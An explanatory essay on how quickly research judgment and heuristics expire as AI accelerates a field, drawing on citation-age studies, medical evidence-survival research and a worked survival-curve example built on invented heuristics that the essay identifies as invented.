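# How quickly research judgment goes out of date when AI speeds up a field

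## The argument that faster research makes research judgment expire sooner

Research taste is learned judgment about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Scientists depend on it because they can rarely work out in advance which of several plausible projects will succeed, and they cannot try them all. They develop it by choosing a direction, seeing how it turns out and choosing a little better next time. AI systems that do research acquire something similar from the papers and records in their training data and from the results of their own experiments. In both cases the judgment is based on how past research turned out, so it can go out of date as the field changes. In 2025 the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut pointed out that this happens fastest in fast-moving fields, which raises the question of what happens to research taste when AI speeds a field up.

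Suppose a student trains programs to sort customer emails by topic. On the first few projects, the student spends weeks on clever changes to the model and gains little, while collecting more labelled emails helps every time. The student learns to try a larger dataset first. A rule of thumb like this is called a research heuristic, and research taste consists largely of such heuristics, many of which researchers could not put into words. A few years later, the student starts from a large language model already trained on much of the internet. Adding more emails now helps almost nothing, but removing the mislabelled ones helps a great deal. The old rule was right while data were scarce, and it stopped applying once they no longer were.

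Drift is change over time in how well particular research choices work. It can be gradual or sudden. A research regime is a period in which roughly the same heuristics hold in a field. The student's rule worked in one regime and failed in the next. Some rules fail early and others last for decades, so a whole body of judgment needs an average measure. Its half-life is the time it takes for half of a set of once-sound heuristics to stop holding. If the student had written down twenty rules that worked in 2020, and ten of them still worked in 2024, the half-life would be four years. The term comes from radioactive decay, but heuristics need not fail at a steady rate as atoms do. A change of regime may make a dozen fail in a month after years in which none did.

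*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of research taste in AI systems, divides taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. It distinguishes taste from implementation, which means writing, debugging and running code. Researchers discover mistakes in some parts of taste sooner than in others. The flaws in a badly designed experiment often show within hours or days, but researchers may not know for months or years whether the problem was worth the effort.

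The question matters most for recursive research automation, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for the furthest form of this, a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says AI has not reached that point. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). A month later, Jaffe and Sherburn reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much experimental computing as the best human expert to reach the same score on set problems. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is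 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarised an estimate by the evaluation group METR that capabilities at Anthropic were by then advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate.

### The steps of the argument

The case for faster expiry has four premises and draws two conclusions from them.

1. People and AI systems fit their research taste to past conditions, because past outcomes are what they learn it from.
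2. Progress in a field changes those conditions, so that some choices that used to pay off no longer do.
3. Automation speeds up progress.
4. Research taste therefore expires sooner in calendar time.
5. Fresh outcomes, from which anyone could relearn it, remain scarce.
6. Relearning may therefore hold automated research back.

Only the step to earlier expiry is arithmetic. Let *k* be the speed-up factor, or how many times faster a field progresses than before automation. If a set of heuristics has a half-life of *H* years at the old pace, and progress makes them fail, half of them fail after *H*/*k* years at the new pace. The student's four years become one year when *k* is 4, and six months when *k* is 8.

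Dividing *H* by *k* is accurate only if research judgment goes out of date solely because the field progresses. Chip prices, funders' priorities and regulations also affect which projects are worth doing, and they needn't change faster because AI systems run the experiments. Even faster progress in the field may not make judgment expire sooner. If AI systems used their speed to make small improvements to known methods, scores on standard tests might rise four times as fast while the old heuristics stayed valid for as long as before. Automation can also shorten the half-life by making some rules obsolete directly. "Don't start anything that takes a fortnight to code" stopped being sound advice once a machine could write the code in an hour, even if the field had made no other progress. So *H*/*k* is a reasonable first estimate, but the true half-life could be longer or shorter.

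The four premises are empirical. Hardly anyone would dispute that taste comes from past outcomes. Progress plainly changes whether the student's rule pays off, but it doesn't change the value of some other heuristics, such as comparing a treatment with a control group. The open question is what share of a field's heuristics progress makes obsolete, and how quickly. Researchers can estimate how much automation speeds up a field, though with wide margins of error. The supply of fresh outcomes is the least settled of the four. The conclusion that relearning may hold automation back also depends on how much good judgment contributes to progress compared with the number of experiments.

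### Research taste as capital that depreciates

Sourbut makes an economic version of the argument. In his 2025 essay on exploration in AI, he writes that research output depends on how many experiments researchers run, how much general insight they draw from each result, and how well they choose what to try. They choose through explicit planning and taste, which he describes as a learned feel for the value of information. Children and young animals evolved a built-in version of this in play and curiosity, through which they learn to handle their own bodies and one another. But researchers have no instinct for which experiment will reveal most about a new material or an unfamiliar mathematical object, so they need experience in the domain itself.

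He then treats taste as a kind of capital, which takes investment to build, gives a return for a while and loses value. It can lose value because the research frontier moves and makes good intuitions outdated, or because the people who hold it age, get distracted or become less sharp. Ageing matters little for software, which its owners can store and copy exactly, but the moving frontier affects people and machines alike. Sourbut writes that depreciation is slow in steady fields but can be very rapid in fast ones such as AI, where it is even more important to keep acquiring taste.

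If taste is capital, a single large investment in it does not last. A factory owner whose machines wear out in ten years can pay for new ones from ten years of sales, but if they wear out in one year, the owner must reinvest every year just to keep the same capacity. Sourbut applies this to taste in a later comment, where he calls it a stock that experiments refill. On his account, heuristics are models that generalise only partly beyond the experiments they came from, and each advance takes their user further from those experiments. Experience can also come second-hand, through textbooks or interviews with experts. An AI company might therefore feed its systems everything that experts have written or can be persuaded to explain, and get a large boost to their taste all at once. But the boost would depreciate like the rest of the stock. Sourbut thinks it would probably run out before the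 systems reached the frontier, though he says he does not know how far it would take them.

Sourbut lists several other things he does not know. The main one is how far taste generalises within a domain, or equivalently, how fast it goes out of date as the field advances. He suspects the second may be easier to measure. Another is how soon extra reasoning about experimental design stops helping. A system that thinks a hundred times faster than a person could in principle make up for weak taste by thinking more about each choice, but he tentatively believes the gains fall off sharply until new results come in.

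He also asks how many outcomes an AI system needs in order to learn, and how that number changes as systems grow. The answer may depend on whether the system learns through further training, which changes the network itself, or from examples it is given while it works. He also asks whether research on using computing more efficiently yields improvements at the same rate as research on learning from fewer examples. He expects not, partly because gains in computing efficiency are easier to verify. If he is right, automated research may improve at running experiments before it improves at learning from them.

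Sourbut gives no numbers for any of these quantities, so his model is compatible with judgment that lasts a decade or only a month, and the practical implications of the two are very different.

### Whether outcomes stay scarce

The argument's weakest premise is that research outcomes stay scarce while everything else speeds up. If a research group learns how ten of its choices of problem turned out each year, and its judgment has a half-life of four years, it has forty outcomes per half-life from which to replace the rules that fail. If the field moves four times as fast, the half-life drops to one year and the group has only ten. But this assumes that the group still gets ten outcomes a year, even though progress comes largely from experiments, which also produce the outcomes. If outcomes also arrive four times as fast, the group again has forty per half-life and is no worse off. The argument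 therefore holds only if the feedback rate, meaning the number of usable research outcomes per unit of time, grows more slowly than the field's rate of progress.

Limited computing power might restrict how many experiments researchers can learn from. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, sets out the sceptic's case that machine learning researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and that a million extra AI researchers bring no extra chips. He rejects most of it. He argues that researchers need experiments, and that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many on the same chips, as long as it holds the capability of the models in them fixed. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and that the number of those does not grow. Davidson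 replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller ones. He adds that the number of near-full-size experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms did not improve more slowly. In reply to the depreciation argument, he also told Sourbut that AI systems have an advantage in learning from whatever experiments there are, since every copy can learn from what all the others have seen.

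The ten-year record is fair evidence that a field can keep advancing with few full-size trials. It is weaker evidence about research judgment, because researchers in that decade had years to learn which small-scale results carried over to large models. The rule of thumb that what works in small models will work in large ones can also go out of date. A thousand small experiments might confirm that a larger dataset helps small models and still mislead researchers about the next large model.

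In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automated researchers shut inside a data centre would have plenty of scores but lack evidence that the scores meant anything, because whether a drone design or a business strategy is any good emerges only when people use it. Progress would be "bottlenecked on signal". He points to SWE-Bench, a test in which AI systems repair faults in real software. The people who maintain that software would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept. Reed calls the essay a polemic, and his main target is the idea that automated AI research would quickly produce mastery of everything else. He makes an exception for coding, where the written record contains the work itself. Much of AI research is coding, so the premise that outcomes are scarce is harder to defend for AI research than for medicine or management. But his complaint about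 graders applies to AI research too, because a system that relearns its taste from benchmark scores may learn only which experiments raise those scores.

Outcome latency, the delay between choosing a direction and knowing whether it was a good choice, is harder to dismiss, because more machines do not always shorten it. Jaffe and Sherburn make a related point about their test, in which each system runs one experiment at a time. They say a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a bigger cluster of chips only allows more experiments in each round. They also say they designed their tasks to be easy to verify, with quick feedback, and they gave every participant the research problem ready-made. Opus 5.5's lead over the human experts therefore comes from the part of taste where outcomes are most plentiful, and it does not show how well such a system would choose the problem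 itself.

Even if outcomes do stay scarce, stale judgment harms some fields more than others. Sourbut treats progress as the quality of the choices multiplied by the number of experiments, so a laboratory with poor judgment can compensate by running more experiments if they are quick and inexpensive. Those experiments also produce plenty of outcomes, from which the laboratory can relearn quickly. The harm is greatest where each trial is slow or expensive, because a bad choice there wastes the most and researchers learn the least per month. The slowdown would partly limit itself, because a slower field would also drift more slowly, and the heuristics that still worked would last longer.

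## Measuring how fast a field's literature ages

Sourbut left open how quickly research taste loses its value, and nobody keeps a dated list of a field's heuristics that could be used to measure this. Reference lists, however, show what researchers still found worth citing when they finished a paper, and librarians and information scientists have used them for decades to estimate how fast a literature goes out of use. If papers now drop out of reference lists sooner than they once did, the judgment people built on those papers may be going out of date sooner too. But cited papers also get newer on average for reasons unrelated to judgment, the biggest being growth in the number of papers.

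### The citation half-life

Reference age is the number of years between a paper and a work it cites. Suppose a paper from 2022 cites nine works that are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 19 and 36 years old. The median age, 3 years, is the citation half-life. The mean is 8.6 years because the two oldest works raise it. Most reference lists are similarly lopsided, so a field's mean reference age is usually well above its median. A mean from one study therefore can't be compared with a median from another.

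The idea that literature has a half-life is usually traced to *The "half-life" of some scientific and technical literatures* (Burton and Kebler, 1960). Burton and Kebler compared the ageing of literature with radioactive decay and hoped the comparison would help libraries plan their collections. *Unfounded attribution of the "half-life" index-number of literature obsolescence* (Száva-Kováts, 2002) showed that they should be neither credited with the idea nor blamed for it. Other writers had used the term earlier, and Burton and Kebler granted the idea only "some validity", arguing that the half-life of literature differs in nature from that of radioactive material. In 1961 Burton proposed the plainer name "median age", which did not catch on.

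Their doubts were reasonable, because an unread paper, unlike a decayed atom, can come back into use. For example, LSTM, a neural network design that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, became prominent only later, as computing advanced. In this literature, "half-life" can also mean the time a paper takes to receive half of all the uses it will ever get. Line and Sandison (1974), in *Progress in Documentation*, complained that writers on obsolescence very rarely defined it and often took its practical value for granted.

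### How growth makes a literature look younger

*The 'Half-Life' of Periodical Literature* (Line, 1970) distinguishes real from apparent obsolescence. Real obsolescence is when a paper becomes less useful as it ages. Apparent obsolescence is the aging that reference lists show, which includes the effect of the field's growth. A field that publishes more every year has more new papers than old ones to cite, so its reference lists will contain mostly new papers even if the old ones are just as good.

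A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose authors pick their references at random from everything their field has ever published, and the number of new papers grows steadily at a rate *g* per year. The field was smaller in the past, so the number of papers of age *a* is proportional to e^(−*ga*). Half of all papers are younger than the age *m* at which e^(−*gm*) equals one half, which gives

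*m* = ln 2 / *g*

The median reference age is also the time in which the field's output doubles. It is 13.9 years in a field that grows 5% a year and 2.8 years in one that grows 25%. Someone who compared the two fields by their reference lists would conclude that the faster-growing field's literature went out of date five times as fast, although no paper in either field had lost any of its value.

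Now suppose papers do become less useful, so that an author's chance of citing any particular paper falls at a rate *μ* per year as it ages. The two rates add up, and the median becomes

*m* = ln 2 / (*g* + *μ*)

A median of 2.8 years could therefore come from 25% growth with no real obsolescence, or from 5% growth with 20% obsolescence, which would halve a paper's usefulness every three and a half years. To find out which is true, a researcher has to measure growth separately and subtract it: *μ* = ln 2 / *m* − *g*.

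Real fields do not grow at a constant rate, but Egghe and Rousseau, in *Aging, obsolescence, impact, growth and utilization*, showed how to correct a set of citations for any known pattern of growth. *The Use of Older Literature and Its Obsolescence* (1971) recommends dividing the number of citations to papers of each age by the number of papers of that age, which gives the uses per item. It finds the half-life unsuitable as a measure without some such correction.

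A researcher could instead start from a set of old papers and count how often later authors cite them. Egghe (1993), in *On the influence of growth on obsolescence*, proved that with this method growth makes obsolescence look slower rather than faster. Intuitively, a growing field has more authors each year who might cite an old paper. If his assumption of steady exponential rates holds, the real rate of obsolescence should lie between the higher estimate from reference lists and the lower one from counting later citations. Few studies of fast-moving fields report both estimates.

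Line also reported a warning from another writer, Bourne. Half-lives differed so much between studies that many of the figures held only for the particular sample of papers or readers, and could not be used to distinguish reliably between subjects.

### A century of reference lists

Larivière, Archambault and Gingras (2007), in *Long-term variations in the aging of scientific literature*, used reference lists from 1900 to 2004 to show that journals in medicine, natural science and engineering cited older work in 2004 than in 1955. Several writers in the 1960s and 1970s had predicted the opposite, that literature would go out of date sooner as science sped up. In natural science and engineering, the median reference age rose from about 4.5 years in 1955 to more than 7 in 2004, and in medicine it rose from about 4.5 to 5.5. From the early 1970s, the share of references to papers between 21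 and 50 years old more than doubled in natural science and engineering.

The two world wars help to explain why. References became markedly older during both because journals published fewer papers and authors had less new work to cite, not because knowledge became more durable. After 1945 the number of papers grew quickly, and the mean reference age fell for three decades. When growth slowed, the mean age rose again in natural science and engineering. Larivière and colleagues also compared the mean age of cited papers with the mean age of all the papers in their database. The two moved roughly together, as if authors had drawn their references at random from the existing literature.

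They also suggested that science had entered a settled period, with no major revolution since the mid-1970s. Their own result undercuts this inference, because if reference age mostly follows the growth rate, slower growth would make references older with or without a revolution.

Two subfields went against the trend. Reference age began to fall in astronomy and astrophysics in 1991, when arXiv opened, and in nuclear and particle physics in the mid-1990s. ArXiv is a server where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. Larivière and colleagues attribute both declines to faster access. If authors can read a result a year sooner, they can cite it a year sooner, so their reference lists get younger even though the older papers are as good as before.

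### Machine learning compared with other fields

The reference lists of machine learning papers have become much younger. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, collected about 300,000 papers posted on arXiv between 2013 and 2022 in 15 fields. Four of these were branches of AI, including natural language processing (NLP). The mean age of references in the AI fields fell from above 12 years to below 7, a drop of 43% on average. It fell by 4% in four other computer science fields and rose by 4% in seven fields outside computer science.

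One category, general AI, raises the starting figure of 12 years considerably. Its mean dropped from 17.6 to 12.2 years between 2013 and 2014. The mean for the other three AI fields together still fell substantially, from about 10.5 years to 6.6. In NLP, the share of references to works at least ten years old fell from 14% to under 4%. The decline had almost stopped by 2020, and mean ages hardly changed over the next two years.

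Earlier writers had called the trend in NLP "citation amnesia", a bias that makes researchers forget older work. Nguyen and Eger disagree, saying that all the AI fields show the same pattern and that it is a natural result of how fast these fields move. Submissions to the main NLP conferences rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, so they write that 2022 could count as five years by 2013 standards.

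Nguyen and Eger mention two reasons a field can move fast. More people can write papers, which raises *g*, or new methods can displace old ones, which raises *μ*. Only displacement would make researchers' heuristics go out of date.

Their data make it possible to roughly separate the effect of a field's growth from researchers' choices about what to cite. For each field, the table lists the median reference age they observed and the median that random citing would produce, given a growth rate estimated from their counts of arXiv submissions.

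| Field | Growth per year, 2013–2022 | Median age if authors cited at random | Actual median age, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | 39% | 1.8 years | 3 years |
| Computer vision | 34% | 2.0 years | 4 years |
| Machine learning | 33% | 2.1 years | 4 years |
| Partial differential equations | 6% | 10.7 years | 12 years |
| Particle physics (theory for experiments) | 1% | 57 years | 8 years |

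In the three AI fields, authors cite older work than they would if they chose papers at random. Growth in submissions more than accounts for how recent their references are, leaving no obsolescence to explain. Taken literally, the correction for growth gives a negative *μ*, which would mean that papers become more useful with age. More likely, arXiv counts exaggerate growth. Many researchers who already wrote papers began posting them there during these years, and authors also cite work from outside their own arXiv category.

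Conference submissions are a better guide to how much NLP itself grew. They rose by about 18% a year, which would give a median of 3.8 years under random citing. The actual median was 3 years, which leaves a *μ* of about 5% a year, meaning that an NLP paper's usefulness has a real half-life of around 14 years. This estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the median. A median of 2.5 years would give a real half-life of 7 years, and one of 3.5 years would give 40.

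Particle physics shows how misleading the uncorrected figures can be. Its median reference age of 8 years looks long compared with NLP's, but the field was hardly growing, so growth explains very little of it. Even if its literature had grown at 5% a year over the long run, random citing would give a median of 13.9 years, well above the observed 8, so papers in particle physics do seem to go out of use. Their real half-life is somewhere between 9 and 19 years, depending on the growth rate. These numbers are not enough to say with confidence that work in NLP goes out of use faster.

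In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that growth explains the trend. They sampled papers from 20 fields, published between 1980 and 2023, from a database of about 240 million. NLP papers cited more and more old work until 2015, after which the share of references over ten years old fell by 12.8% from its peak. In machine learning, the share fell by 5.5%. The average across all 20 fields also fell by 2.2% after 2019. Many fields outside AI have therefore begun to cite less old work, a change that did not appear in Nguyen and Eger's smaller set of fields.

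To control for growth, Wahle and colleagues divided mean reference age by the logarithm of the number of papers published that year. The adjusted figure for NLP still fell by 10.4%, so they conclude that the number of papers is not the direct cause. They suggest that reviewers may favour recent references, that pressure to publish leads researchers to split their work into smaller papers, and that preprint servers make new work available immediately.

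But the adjustment controls for the wrong quantity. In the model above, reference age depends on the literature's growth rate, not its size. If a field publishes 10,000 papers one year and 12,500 the next, the logarithm of its output rises by only 2%, yet continued growth at that rate would bring the median reference age down to about three years. In a field that grows steadily, the adjusted age would fall every year even if authors never changed how they cited. Wahle and colleagues also describe the 12.8% sometimes as a decline in average reference age and sometimes as a decline in the share of old references, so it is hard to tell how much difference their adjustment made.

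The differences between fields provide better evidence. Many fields grew, but their reference ages did not all change in the same way. Over the whole period, years with more papers tended to have older references in physics and mathematics, while the link was weak in NLP. In computer science, more papers went with older references from 2000 to 2010 but with younger ones from 2010 to 2020. Something besides the number of papers must therefore affect reference age. It could be a change in growth rates, easier access to old or new papers, changes in reviewing, or real obsolescence, but these data aren't enough to determine which.

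The dispute over bias therefore leaves mostly open how quickly research judgment goes out of date. Fields with many newcomers may naturally cite younger work, as Nguyen and Eger argue, but that does not mean the older work has stopped being useful. If Wahle and colleagues are right that researchers neglect good old papers, then reference lists make judgment seem to go out of date faster than it does.

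### The surge in AI-assisted papers

Both data sets end by 2023, before AI tools began to change how many papers researchers write. arXiv received about 9,900 submissions in September 2016 and about 40,400 in September 2026, according to a summary of arXiv's figures by Torres (2026) in *No. 028*. The latest figure was twice that of two years before (Avasthi, 2026), so the first doubling took about eight years and the second took two. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years. In October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month but still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

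The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for 2025 and about 800 for 2026. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the STOC committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules. The public list for STOC 2027 has 1,665, even though each author was limited to five. The committee also reports that submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in successive years. The committee says that AI tools now let people make progress on important problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them.

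These papers can appear in reference lists quickly. The STOC call for papers requires authors to post every submission on arXiv before the deadline, so other researchers can cite it months before the committee accepts or rejects it.

The median age of a field's references can fall even when all its old heuristics remain sound. For example, in a hypothetical field that has grown at 5% a year for a long time and whose authors cite at random, the median is 13.9 years. If AI tools then double the number of papers researchers write each year, and output goes back to growing at 5%, the median drops to 12.9 years after one year and 9.9 after five. It reaches a low of about 8 years, a fall of about 40%, roughly eight years after the doubling, and then slowly climbs back. If output instead kept doubling every year, the median would approach one year.

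Authors who use AI may not cite at random. An AI research assistant that can search the whole literature might find good papers from the 1980s that a busy person would never find. Larivière and colleagues discuss an earlier prediction that online databases would lead scientists to older work. They think databases contributed to the rise in reference age, though the rise began before such tools were common. AI tools might also copy the references in other recent papers, which would favour work that is already popular. AI could therefore raise or lower reference age, and its effect would be mixed with that of the literature's growth.

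### From old papers to outdated judgment

Even a perfect correction for growth would only show how fast authors stop citing papers, not how fast heuristics stop working. The student from the previous section might keep citing the paper that introduced a set of labelled emails long after "try a larger dataset first" had stopped being good advice. Citations can also stop while an idea is still useful, because it has become so familiar that nobody cites a source for it. Physicists rely on Newton's laws without citing him, and no one cites the first person to compare a treatment with a control group. A new paper can also replace an old one in reference lists while recommending the same thing.

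Citations follow judgment more closely when a heuristic is tied to a particular tool. Nguyen and Eger describe a case in NLP, where researchers had for years scored computer-generated text with automatic measures from the early 2000s. In the late 2010s, better measures quickly replaced these, and citations moved to the new ones. Researchers who were used to relying on the standard score had to relearn which one to use. Sudden shifts like this in what a field cites would be a more informative sign of a new research regime than the average age of everything in its bibliographies.

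Averages also hide how much the parts of a bibliography differ in age. Wahle and colleagues found that the engineering work cited in NLP papers is about 4 years old on average, while the cited work in mathematics and linguistics is about 13. Some of the knowledge NLP researchers use seems to last much longer than the rest, though part of the gap could exist because the cited fields grew at different rates.

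A more basic difficulty is that reference age cannot by itself show whether automation makes judgment expire sooner. Suppose automation lets a field publish the same sequence of papers in a quarter of the time. The field then grows four times as fast, so if papers cite earlier work at random, the median reference age falls to a quarter of what it was. If papers do become obsolete, and this also happens four times as fast, the median again falls to a quarter. The expiry argument predicts that the half-life of heuristics will shrink from *H* to *H*/*k*, but reference age would shrink by the same factor *k* whether or not any heuristic had expired. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to check whether the old findings and working rules still hold.

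## Measuring how long findings and working rules hold

Medical researchers have often checked whether old findings still hold, because doctors act on them. They have estimated a half-life of 45 years for conclusions about liver disease and five and a half years for reviews of treatments. Much of the difference comes from what each group counted as a failure. Anyone measuring the half-life of research heuristics also has to define failure, preferably before counting.

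### Conclusions about liver disease and reviews of treatments

In *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002) extracted the main conclusion from each of 474 articles on cirrhosis and hepatitis from 1945 to 1999. Six liver specialists, who did not know when or where a conclusion had appeared, judged whether it was still true in 2000. They rated 60% of the conclusions true, 19% obsolete but not false, and 21% false.

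A conclusion from 1995 that was still true in 2000 had lasted at least five years, but nobody could tell how much longer it would last. Survival analysis, which medical researchers also use for patients still alive when a study ends, treats such a conclusion as censored, counting it as true for five years and then removing it from the calculation. On this basis, the half-life of conclusions was 45 years. Poynard and colleagues had expected conclusions from better-designed studies to last longer, but they found no clear advantage. Whether a trial had found an effect did matter, since among randomised trials 68% of negative conclusions lasted 50 years, compared with 14% of positive ones.

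The specialists judged every conclusion in 2000, so one from 1950 that researchers overturned in 1960 was recorded as lasting 50 years. Clough, in *Keeping up with medical 'truth'*, noted that survival fell suddenly from 50% at 45 years to 26% at 50. This dating probably explains much of the drop. In a 2009 update, reported in *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (2010), Poynard, Thabut and colleagues estimated the year each conclusion failed. The half-life was still 45 years, but 40% of positive conclusions and 72% of negative ones now lasted 50 years.

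The update also tests whether conclusions fail at a constant rate, as radioactive atoms do. At a constant rate with a half-life of 45 years, about 37 of the 285 conclusions still standing in 2000 should have failed by 2009, but only three did. A constant rate therefore fits these results badly, although most of the specialists were reassessing their own earlier verdicts, which may have made them slow to change their minds.

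Exponential decay also fits the estimates for surgery poorly. According to The Rheumatologist's *Scientometrics & the Study of Being Wrong*, Hall and Platell estimated in 1997 that the surgical literature lost 0.75% of its truth each year and had a half-life of 45 years. If 0.75% of the remaining true statements failed each year, the half-life would be 92 years. The two estimates would agree if about a sixth of all the statements had been wrong from the start and another 0.75% of the original total had failed each year.

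Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, set a much lower bar for failure. They followed 100 reviews that each pooled trials of a treatment, and looked for signals that the review needed updating. *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* defines these signals, which include new trials that change the size of an effect by half or more, or that reveal a new harm. The median review lasted 5.5 years before such a signal appeared. A signal appeared within two years for 23% of the reviews, and by the day of publication for 7%.

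If new trials halved a drug's estimated benefit, a review of the drug would fail by this standard, but its conclusion that the drug works could still be true by Poynard's. A research heuristic can also fail by one standard and hold by the other. Knowing that a larger dataset helps may be enough to choose between two projects, but setting a budget requires knowing how much it helps.

A changed verdict does not always mean that the old one was wrong. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) looked at 1,535 medical questions that Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had reviewed more than once. The verdict changed on 512 of them, but for 237 of those the earlier verdict had been "not enough information". Vladika and colleagues also put the 512 questions to eight language models, which gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time. They take this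 as evidence that the models rely on outdated knowledge, but random guessing among the three possible verdicts would produce the outdated one a third of the time. The models' worse performance on questions from recent years is better evidence.

### Practices and guidelines

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) covers ten years of articles in one leading medical journal, 363 of which tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) found the practice no better than a lesser alternative, and 138 (38%) confirmed it. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) reports 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials. That is 13% of all the trials, many of which tested new treatments, and 24% of the 1,644 that tested established practices.

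Neither group recorded how long each practice had been in use, so neither figure is a half-life. The figures also don't measure what share of all medical practice is mistaken, because researchers have more reason to test a practice they already doubt. A laboratory that retested only the heuristics it doubted would overestimate how many of its heuristics had failed.

Guidelines offer a more complete list because committees revise them as a whole. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared 619 of the strongest recommendations in American heart guidelines with the next version of each guideline. Committees kept 80%, weakened or reversed 9%, and dropped 11%. The share they kept ranged from 15% to 94% across guidelines. They kept 90% of recommendations based on several randomised trials and 74% of those based on opinion, so recommendations with better evidence were more likely to last, unlike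 in the liver studies.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has measured how long its guidelines last, both in ordinary conditions and during the COVID-19 pandemic, when conditions changed very fast. *Median life span of a cohort* (2014) gives its clinical guidelines a median life of 60 months. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) followed 1,182 pandemic recommendations and found a median life of 739 days, or about two years. Recommendations about drugs lasted 335 days.

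Advice appeared to expire two and a half times as fast in the pandemic, partly because of closer checking and a stricter definition of failure. NICE normally reassessed a guideline three years after publication, whereas its COVID-19 staff searched for new evidence every week and so found outdated advice sooner. They also updated single recommendations, and McFarlane and colleagues counted even a corrected web link as the end of the old version. Similarly, in automated research, if AI systems reran old comparisons every week, a laboratory would discover sooner which of its heuristics no longer worked, and their measured half-life would shrink even if drift had not sped up.

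The pandemic recommendations did not fail at a constant rate. The share still standing fell from a half to a quarter in 42 days, whereas at a constant rate this would have taken another two years. More than half of the recommendations concerned how to organise services, and NICE withdrew many of these, probably in batches. This pattern looks more like a change of research regime than steady decay.

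### Where the "half-life of skills" comes from

Popular estimates of the half-life of skills are far shorter than the 45 years estimated for conclusions about liver disease, and most are given without supporting data. Around 1963, Time magazine put the professional half-life of new engineering graduates at about ten years "by one estimate", without saying whose. A 1971 newspaper article, *Working world's obsolescence*, drew on a writer named Burack and gave a figure of four to seven years for an engineer who had graduated in 1960.

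The best-known numbers appear in Smerdon's *Lifelong Learning for Engineers*, written after a workshop at the US National Academy of Engineering. They are 7.5 years for mechanical engineers, 5 for electrical engineers and 2.5 for software engineers. Smerdon credits them to "a group of experts" a decade earlier, doesn't explain how the experts arrived at them, and adds that the true numbers were "surely even smaller" by the time of writing. Writers today often give 2.5 years for technical skills in general, though it is unclear whether that number comes from Smerdon's experts. The series from ten years to 2.5 combines different people's opinions about different groups of engineers, so it is not a record of accelerating change.

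In medicine, *Providing the Highest Quality of Care with a Shortening Half-Life* attributes a half-life of 3.5 years to a 2011 study that it does not name. The study is probably Densen's *Challenges and Opportunities Facing Medical Education* (2011), which gives 3.5 years as the doubling time of medical knowledge. If so, someone confused how fast knowledge grows with how fast it goes out of date, which is also the main mistake to avoid when reading citation half-lives.

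### Drawing a survival curve for a field's heuristics

A research group can estimate the half-life of its own heuristics in four steps.

1. List the heuristics, with the year the group adopted each. Old course notes, tutorials and laboratory guides are better sources than memory, because people remember the rules that became famous. Ioannidis (2005), for instance, followed only highly cited clinical studies, whose fate may differ from that of ordinary ones.
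2. Write down what counts as failure before checking any of them. One workable definition is that, in a fair comparison on the field's current problems, following the rule no longer gives better results than ignoring it. Date the failure from the earliest evidence, not from the day the group noticed.
3. Treat the rules that still hold as censored.
4. Start the curve at 100%. Each time a rule fails, multiply the current share by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of rules known to have lasted that long and *d* is the number that failed at that point.

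The ten heuristics below are invented. The imaginary group that uses them sorts customer emails by topic, like the student in the earlier example, and checked its rules in 2026.

| Invented heuristic | Adopted | Failed | Years held | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain only the last layer of a ready-made network | 2019 | 2020 | 1 | 90% |
| Put three worked examples in every prompt | 2021 | 2023 | 2 | 80% |
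| Fix wrong labels before collecting more emails | 2023 | still holds | 3+ | 80% |
| Train a separate model for each language | 2018 | 2022 | 4 | 69% |
| Test every model on last month's emails | 2021 | still holds | 5+ | 69% |
| Delete common words such as "the" | 2013 | 2019 | 6 | 55% |
| Try a larger dataset first | 2014 | 2021 | 7 | 41% |
| Compare every new method with the simplest one | 2018 | still holds | 8+ | 41% |
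| Read fifty errors by hand before changing the model | 2016 | still holds | 10+ | 41% |
| Keep test emails out of the training data | 2014 | still holds | 12+ | 41% |

Seven rules had lasted four years when the rule about separate models failed at that age, and the other six survived. The share therefore fell from 80% to 80% × 6/7, or 69%. The half-life is seven years, when the curve first drops below half. If the group had looked only at the five rules that failed, it would have found a median of four years and concluded that its judgment expired much sooner than it did.

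Ten rules are too few for a precise answer. With the standard formula for the margin of error, the share surviving at seven years ranges from about 7% to 76%. One debatable entry can also change the result. If separate models still work best for a few rare languages, for example, the rule has narrowed but not failed outright. If the group counts it as still holding, the curve never falls below 53%, and the half-life is longer than the period the record covers. Drawing the curve twice, once with narrowed rules counted as failures and once without, is safer.

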